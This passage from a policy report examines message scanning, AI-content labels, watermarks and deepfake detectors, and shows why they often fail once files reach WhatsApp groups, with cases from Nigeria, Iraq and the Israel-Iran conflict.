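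Most of the debate has been about images of child sexual abuse. In 2021 Apple announced a system that would have reported an account after about 30 matches with known images, and dropped it the following year after strong criticism. Ian Levy and Crispin Robinson, senior technical officials at the British intelligence agency GCHQ, defended the general approach in *Thoughts on Child Safety on Commodity Platforms* (2022) and argued that developers could make it safe in many situations. Their case is strongest for known abuse images, which are illegal to possess in any context.

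In *Bugs in Our Pockets* (2021), Hal Abelson, Ross Anderson and twelve other computer scientists argued against scanning because it gives every phone a surveillance tool that governments can redirect by changing the list of material it searches for. They also argued that offenders can learn to evade scanning, while ordinary users cannot see what it looks for. In 2023 the British government conceded that nobody yet had the technology to scan WhatsApp and Signal messages securely, but its Online Safety Act lets the regulator require scanning if the technology becomes available. The European Commission has promised a technology roadmap on lawful access to encrypted data.

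Incitement is much harder to detect than known abuse images because a new rumour is not on any list, so the app would need a classifier. Suppose people in a country send a billion messages a day and 1,000 of them incite violence. A classifier that caught 90% of those and wrongly flagged one harmless message in a thousand would report 900 real cases and about a million innocent ones. Real classifiers would probably do worse in Oromo or Hausa, and no police force could read a million messages a day.

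The proposal to check pictures against a list of those debunked by fact-checkers is milder, because the check reports nothing to anyone. Police would not receive the million false alarms, but a government could still press the company to add true pictures to the list.

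## Labels, watermarks and detectors after a file enters a group chat

Companies can mark every file their AI generators produce, so identifying an AI-made video seems easier for software than judging whether a message will incite a crowd. These marks are a form of content provenance, meaning information attached to a file or hidden in it that records how the file was made. They work best on public platforms whose owners have agreed to read them, and sending a file in an ordinary WhatsApp message removes or hides most of them.

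### From the generator to the group

Suppose the militia in the invented market town wants a video to go with its false warning. A member describes a burning bus to Google's video generator and gets a ten-second clip with two marks.

One kind of label is signed metadata in a format developed by the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group. The generator writes a short record of how it made the file, computes a hash of the video, and signs both with a private key. Anyone with the right software can recompute the hash and check the signature, and a mismatch shows that the video has changed. The World Privacy Forum, a research group, points out that the standard traces a file's history and does not search for signs of a deepfake. A video without a record could be a fake or a genuine recording from a cheap phone.

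The other mark is SynthID, Google's watermark. It shifts the colours of many pixels by amounts too small to see, in a pattern that Google's software can recognise. Because the pattern is part of the picture, it stays when somebody deletes the metadata. A militia that ran an open-weight model on its own computer could leave out both marks.

The member posts the clip on TikTok, which reads C2PA data, labels what it recognises and adds its own invisible watermark. TikTok had labelled more than 3 billion items by July 2026, according to Billo's *Platform AI labeling in 2026*, a guide for advertisers. But AI-made posts often go unlabelled. For Indicator's *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress*, a journalist posted more than 200 AI-made images and videos in early 2026 on five platforms that had promised to label such material. LinkedIn and Pinterest labelled 67%, YouTube about half,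 TikTok about a third, and Instagram 15 of 105 images. In Indicator's first audit, in October 2025, the same five platforms had correctly labelled 169 of 516 posts.

Companies also store the information in different places. *AI disclosure on social media a work in progress*, from the news industry standards body IPTC, explains that Meta's generator used an ordinary photo-metadata field, which LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube did not read, while Google and OpenAI used C2PA, which Instagram apparently did not read. The IPTC also searches the web for signed images. In July 2026 it found C2PA records in 15 of the 6,845 images it had sampled, according to its *C2PA content credentials*.

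Someone then saves the clip and sends it to a WhatsApp group. The label was part of TikTok's page, so the saved file doesn't include it. SoftwareSeni's *Durable Content Credentials* lists WhatsApp, Facebook, Instagram and X among the services that discard C2PA records and all other embedded metadata on upload. GoWin Tools, a file-utilities site, reports that WhatsApp re-encodes a photo sent the usual way and strips its metadata, but delivers a photo sent as a document unchanged. Neither source is a research lab, and GoWin Tools describes photos, not video, but their accounts agree and anyone with two phones can repeat the test. Few people send a shocking video as a document, and a recipient who got one would still need separate software to read the record.

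Stripping metadata also protects people. Photos often contain the coordinates of where they were taken, so a villager who photographs soldiers burning a house is safer if the app deletes that information. A service that wanted to preserve provenance would have to separate the record of which tool made the file from details that could identify a witness.

SynthID is the watermark most likely to reach the group, because Google designed it to withstand compression and cropping. No public test appears to have measured how often it survives being sent through WhatsApp, or through several apps in a row. Even if a watermark survives, people in the group can't see it, so someone would have to suspect the clip and run it through the right company's detector. In August 2026, Indicator looked for such detectors from thirteen companies, found them for six, and fooled all but one.

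### How detectors work

A detector looks for traces that a generator leaves by accident. Developers collect thousands of genuine and fake recordings and train a model to tell them apart. The model gives each new file a score, and the developers choose a threshold above which a file counts as fake. A lower threshold catches more fakes but also flags more genuine files. Researchers often report the equal error rate, the error rate at the threshold where the share of fakes missed equals the share of genuine files flagged. At an equal error rate of 5%, the detector misses 5% of fakes and flags 5% of genuine recordings.

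Compression makes files smaller by discarding details that people barely notice, and many of the traces detectors look for are in those details. Sukhdeve, Storey and Imtiaz (2026), in *Which Acoustic Features Survive Compression*, trained a simple audio detector on 36 measurements of speech. Its equal error rate rose from 9.5% to 23.5% when the test recordings had been compressed differently from the training recordings. The error rate of a version that used only the four most robust measurements rose less, from 17.0% to 22.9%, but ended almost as high. Kim, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Audio Codec for Robust Audio Deepfake Detection*, found that errors increased as they compressed audio into fewer bits, and that some compression methods mainly made genuine speech look fake.

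Video detectors have similar trouble. *Reality Perception Gap* (2026) found that ten rounds of social media compression stripped an AI-made clip of most of the fine detail that many detectors rely on. The tests in *Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events* (2026) are closer to the burning bus. Researchers generated videos of crisis events, matched them with real footage, and imitated the effects of sharing by converting the file, halving its resolution, cutting it to eight frames a second and adding a fake news badge.

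The researchers measured the AUC, the chance that a detector gives a random fake a higher score than a random genuine video. Guessing would score 50%. Conventional detectors averaged 51.4% before the simulated sharing and 47.3% after it. Large AI models that the researchers had tuned for the task caught 46% of the fakes at first, but only 1.4% after the full simulated sharing, because they classified almost every video as real.

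Some detectors still work after compression. The AUC of the motion-analysing detector in *Latent Advection Deficit* (2026) fell only from 85.5% to 84.2% when its developers re-encoded the videos at half the quality setting. It did much worse when they cut the frame rate to ten frames a second, scoring about 60% in a small test on 32 pairs of clips. Training detectors on compressed videos can also help. *Bridging the Gap* (2025) presents software that imitates the compression of platforms such as Facebook and YouTube. Detectors trained on its output did about as well as detectors trained on videos that people had shared. Developers could imitate WhatsApp's compression in the same way.

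### Languages and accents missing from the training data

A detector can also learn patterns in its training data that don't indicate whether a recording is fake. If one speaker appears only in fake recordings, for example, the model may learn to recognise that person's voice. Dar and Ross (2026), in *Probing Speaker Identity Sensitivity in Audio Deepfake Detectors*, give this as one reason a detector with an error rate below 1% on one collection can have a rate twenty times as high on another.

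Accents and languages raise the same problem, because most collections contain a lot of English and very little speech from the countries in this report's cases. *SpeechFake* (2025) trained detectors on English and Chinese and tested them on 46 languages. Errors rose in the unfamiliar ones, notably Hindi, even though the fakes came from the same voice generators. A model first trained on speech in many languages did well in most of them. South Asians make up a quarter of the world's population but hardly appear in the existing collections. *IndieFake Dataset* (Kumar, Verma and More, 2025) tried to fill part of that gap with 27 hours of genuine and fake English from 50 Indian speakers.

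Results for African languages are sparse and uneven. *DeepFense* (2026) reports equal error rates of 14.5% to 15.8% in Swahili for detectors built on one widely used speech model, and about 2% for detectors built on two others. With different training data, German became the hardest of the 23 languages, with error rates of 29% to 36%, so a small digital footprint does not always make a language difficult for detectors. A journalist in Bamako or Jos can't know whether a tool works in Bambara or Hausa unless somebody has tested it in that language.

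The best recent results are far better. In *Neural Defend ARCAS 290M* (2026), the company Neural Defend tested a detector on about 906,000 recordings in 13 languages. The detector missed about one fake in 1,200 and wrongly flagged 0.42% of the genuine speech. The recordings included no Hindi and came from a research collection, not from forwarded voice notes.

### False alarms per 1,000 files

Like message scanning, AI detection produces many false alarms when the target is rare. Suppose 1,000 viral voice recordings circulate in a region and AI made ten of them. That 1% is Garimella's informal estimate for India in 2024, which may be out of date. A detector with an equal error rate of 23.5% would catch about eight of the ten fakes. It would also flag 23.5% of the 990 genuine recordings, or about 233. About 97 of every 100 recordings it flagged would be genuine.

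| Detector | Fakes caught, out of 10 | Genuine files flagged, out of 990 | Flagged files that are fake |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23.5% error, unfamiliar compression (Sukhdeve and colleagues) | 8 | 233 | 3% |
| 9.5% error, familiar compression (Sukhdeve and colleagues) | 9 | 94 | 9% |
| 0.42% false alarms (*Neural Defend ARCAS 290M*) | 10 | 4 | 71% |

The same tool is more useful to a fact-checker, who tests only files that already look suspicious. If AI made 200 of 1,000 such files, roughly the share among the fact-checks that the Indian organisation BOOM published in 2025, the worst detector in the table would flag 153 fakes and 188 genuine files. Those flags would still be nearly useless as verdicts, but they might help the fact-checker decide what to examine first. The best detector would flag about 200 fakes and three genuine files.

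Cleaning up a noisy recording before testing it can make the result less accurate. *AUDDT* (2025) reports that a detector labelled 82% of genuine speech as fake after the speech had been run through enhancement software.

### Expert help for journalists

Journalists who can't tell whether a file is authentic can send it to the Deepfakes Rapid Response Force, which the human rights organisation WITNESS launched in March 2023. WITNESS passes the file to specialists in media forensics, who run their own detection tools, compare the results and explain them in terms that a reporter can publish. The pilot drew on about 40 experts from universities and companies, according to GIJN, a network of investigative journalists.

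WITNESS's *Our Work on AI* promises timely analysis but gives no typical response time. Speed would have mattered in Jaramana. The analysis may also be inconclusive. WITNESS reports that some of the most advanced detection tools gave no reliable result in 36% of the cases it analysed, for reasons such as heavy compression or a lack of suitable training data.

anlen and Wojciak (2025), in *TRIED*, describe several of these failures. A video that supposedly showed the president of the Philippines taking cocaine was too poor for the tools to judge. Loud music covered the useful traces in a recording attributed to the president of Georgia, and overlapping voices did the same in an alleged phone call by an Indian politician. In other cases the experts never received the original file. Wojciak and anlen (2025), in *Five Things 2025 Taught Us About AI Deception and Detection*, describe a clip of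 Israeli strikes on Tehran that somebody had filmed off a monitor, and a supposed WhatsApp conversation of the former Bolivian president Evo Morales that somebody had played on one device and recorded on another. Forwarded files from a village group are likely to arrive in a similar state.

Experts can also run tests that a detector can't. One team cloned a Bolivian businessman's voice to compare the clone with a suspicious recording. Others compare a recording with genuine samples of the person's speech, which shows whether that person is speaking, not just whether AI was used. This would have been the right test for the recording attributed to Marwan Kiwan in Syria. If an activist simply made it by speaking into a phone, an accurate AI detector would have found no sign of AI, and many people would have taken that as proof that Kiwan had insulted the Prophet. But the method needs good samples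 of the speaker's voice, which are harder to find for a local cleric than for a president.

Trained listeners are not a reliable substitute for software. *Same Speaker, Not Human* (2026) tested two forensic voice examiners on genuine and cloned sentences in Czech, the language they work in. One recognised every genuine sentence but missed most of the clones made with a modern commercial tool. The other caught all of those clones but classified most of the genuine sentences as fake. Neither made a mistake when highly certain, so their doubts were informative.

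### Meta's labels and the Oversight Board

Meta removes misinformation from Facebook and Instagram when its expert partners judge it likely to contribute directly to imminent violence or physical harm. For other AI-made material it has three labels. "AI Info" appears when Meta detects metadata from a generator or users disclose that they used AI. "High Risk" and "High Risk AI" are for realistic fakes that could seriously deceive the public on an important matter, and only the company's policy staff can apply them. None of the labels makes Meta show a post to fewer people, though some users see a warning when they try to share it.

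The Oversight Board, which Meta set up to review its moderation decisions, has found large gaps in Meta's labelling. In October 2024, less than two weeks before an election in Iraqi Kurdistan, a party-affiliated news outlet posted a recording in which two leaders of a rival party seemed to plan electoral fraud. Two users reported the post. Meta labelled other copies of the recording, but not this one. The Board's *Alleged Audio Call to Rig Elections in Iraqi Kurdistan*, published in June 2025, required a label on this post too. Meta's labels were not available in Sorani Kurdish, although Facebook was, and the company had no Kurdish-language fact-checkers. Meta replied that it offers labels in more than 70 languages and now applies them to identical copies, except those shared to debunk the content (Meta's *Alleged Audio Call to Rig Elections in Iraqi Kurdistan* (2025)).

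In another case from 2025, somebody added chants supporting Rodrigo Duterte, the former president of the Philippines, to real footage of a protest. Facebook's fact-checking queue was so long that nobody reviewed the video, according to Engadget's *Meta's Oversight Board is fine with leaving manipulated content on Facebook*. Meta's Oversight Board agreed that the video could stay up but wanted it labeled "High Risk".

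On 15 June 2025, two days into the fighting between Israel and Iran, a Facebook page posing as a news source posted an AI-made video of destruction in the Israeli city of Haifa. It received more than 700,000 views. Six users reported it and Meta's software sent it to fact-checkers, but nobody reviewed it. The Oversight Board's *AI-Generated Video in Israel-Iran Conflict* (March 2026) found that Meta did not need to remove the post but should have given it the "High Risk AI" label. Meta had not acted partly because no partner organisation had flagged the post, while many of those partners were telling the Board that the company had become less responsive. Meta investigated the page only after the Board asked about it, then disabled three accounts behind it.

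The Board also learned that Meta could automatically label only still images. For audio and video, the formats that matter most in the cases from Syria and Mali, Meta relied on users to disclose AI use, which a militia would not do.

The Board made seven recommendations, and Mansour, in *Meta Should Move Faster and Bolder on AI Content*, reports that Meta answered on 8 May 2026. Meta declined to write a separate set of rules for AI content and said it already had a process for spotting dangerous misinformation without waiting for partners. It said it had partly implemented three recommendations, on watermarks, provenance and detection tools. It was still assessing whether it could use the high-risk labels more often and publish its penalties for users who fail to disclose AI.

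Even full compliance would have no effect on WhatsApp. Meta owns the app, but end-to-end encryption prevents its staff and software from finding the Haifa video in private groups, and fact-checkers have no queue of WhatsApp posts to review.

A label inside the encrypted chat is technically possible. After decrypting a file, the recipient's phone could read a C2PA record and display a line such as "made with AI", much as it already displays "forwarded". WhatsApp would learn nothing about the message. It would first have to stop discarding the records, and the label would appear only on files from generators that add them, and only if nobody had removed them.

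### Old footage with a new caption

In August 2026, Facebook posts showed a scuffle in a mosque and claimed that young people in Bodinga, a town in Nigeria's Sokoto State, were beating an imam for telling worshippers to support President Bola Tinubu. Africa Check ran a reverse image search on screenshots and found that the same video had been online in December 2025, with Arabic captions that placed it in Nyala, Sudan (*Old Video Falsely Linked to Alleged Assault On Imam in Sokoto State*, allAfrica, 2026). Africa Check could not establish where the video was filmed, but it was months too old to show the alleged attack.

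No AI mark would have caught this, because the footage appears to be an ordinary recording with a false caption. It would have no generator's metadata or watermark, and even a perfect detector would have classified it as real. News outlets had also reported that an assault on an imam in Bodinga had happened, so a fact-check of the video could not tell residents that nothing had occurred. Two months earlier, a Facebook user had shared an old clip of killings as a fresh attack in Imo State, in the south-east, while admitting she did not know where it had happened, according to allAfrica's *Old Video of Killings in Imo Recirculated As a Recent Attack* (2026).

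Searching for earlier copies is the best tool against recycled footage. It can work on a compressed file because it compares what the pictures show, but it needs an earlier copy on the public web. If the first copy had circulated only in private groups, Africa Check might have found nothing.

Sometimes the footage and the caption are both accurate. In October 2026, Nigerian police confirmed that a viral video of a group inciting religious violence came from Zamfara State, and said they would charge a suspect with offences including incitement of hatred (Maishanu, 2026, *How viral video of group inciting religious violence was filmed in Zamfara*). An "authentic" label would, if anything, have made the threat more credible.

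Viewers may also not care whether a video is fake. In 2026, South African anti-immigrant campaigners shared TikTok videos of a movement leader confronting a police officer who was trying to protect foreigners. The clips were obviously AI-made but still circulated widely, according to an Institute for Security Studies analysis on allAfrica, *South Africa's Anti-Immigration Movement Raises the Stakes On Social Media* (2026). Most viewers would have learned nothing new from a label.

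### Genuine recordings that people call fake

Once people know that AI can fake video, a soldier or politician caught on camera can claim that the footage is AI-made. Researchers call this advantage the liar's dividend. Wojciak and anlen write that false accusations of AI use are rising faster than AI manipulation, though they give no figures. Sudan's army has already used this tactic against its rival Hemedti.

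Listeners seem ready to believe claims that genuine recordings are fake. In *Eroding Trust in Real Speech* (2026), 1,768 people judged genuine and synthetic recordings, and they were less accurate on the genuine ones than on most kinds of fake. Poor detectors help the accused make such claims, because a genuine recording that a detector wrongly flags appears to be a proven forgery. In Georgia, a detection tool flagged a video that the authorities were using in court against protesters. The Force's experts found that the tool had reacted to blurring and a red circle that somebody had added to point out a detail.

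A fake of a real event can also help people deny that the event happened, as with the AI-made videos from el-Fasher. The June 2025 attack on Evin prison in Tehran took place, but forensic analysts later judged that a video of it shared by Israel's foreign minister was probably AI-made.

A camera that adds signed metadata to its pictures could help, because the signature can show that nobody has altered them. But a witness in Rakhine or northern Mali is unlikely to own one, and WhatsApp would probably strip the signature anyway. If judges and editors come to expect signatures, footage from an ordinary phone could look more suspicious than it does now.

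Proving that a recording is genuine takes more work than finding a flaw in a fake, because experts have to rule out AI, editing and impersonation. A Spanish-speaking linguist helped confirm that one recording of Evo Morales was authentic by studying his rhythm and grammar. In some other cases the Force's experts did not know the language or the local context, so they had to rely on the tools' results and could not spot the tools' mistakes.
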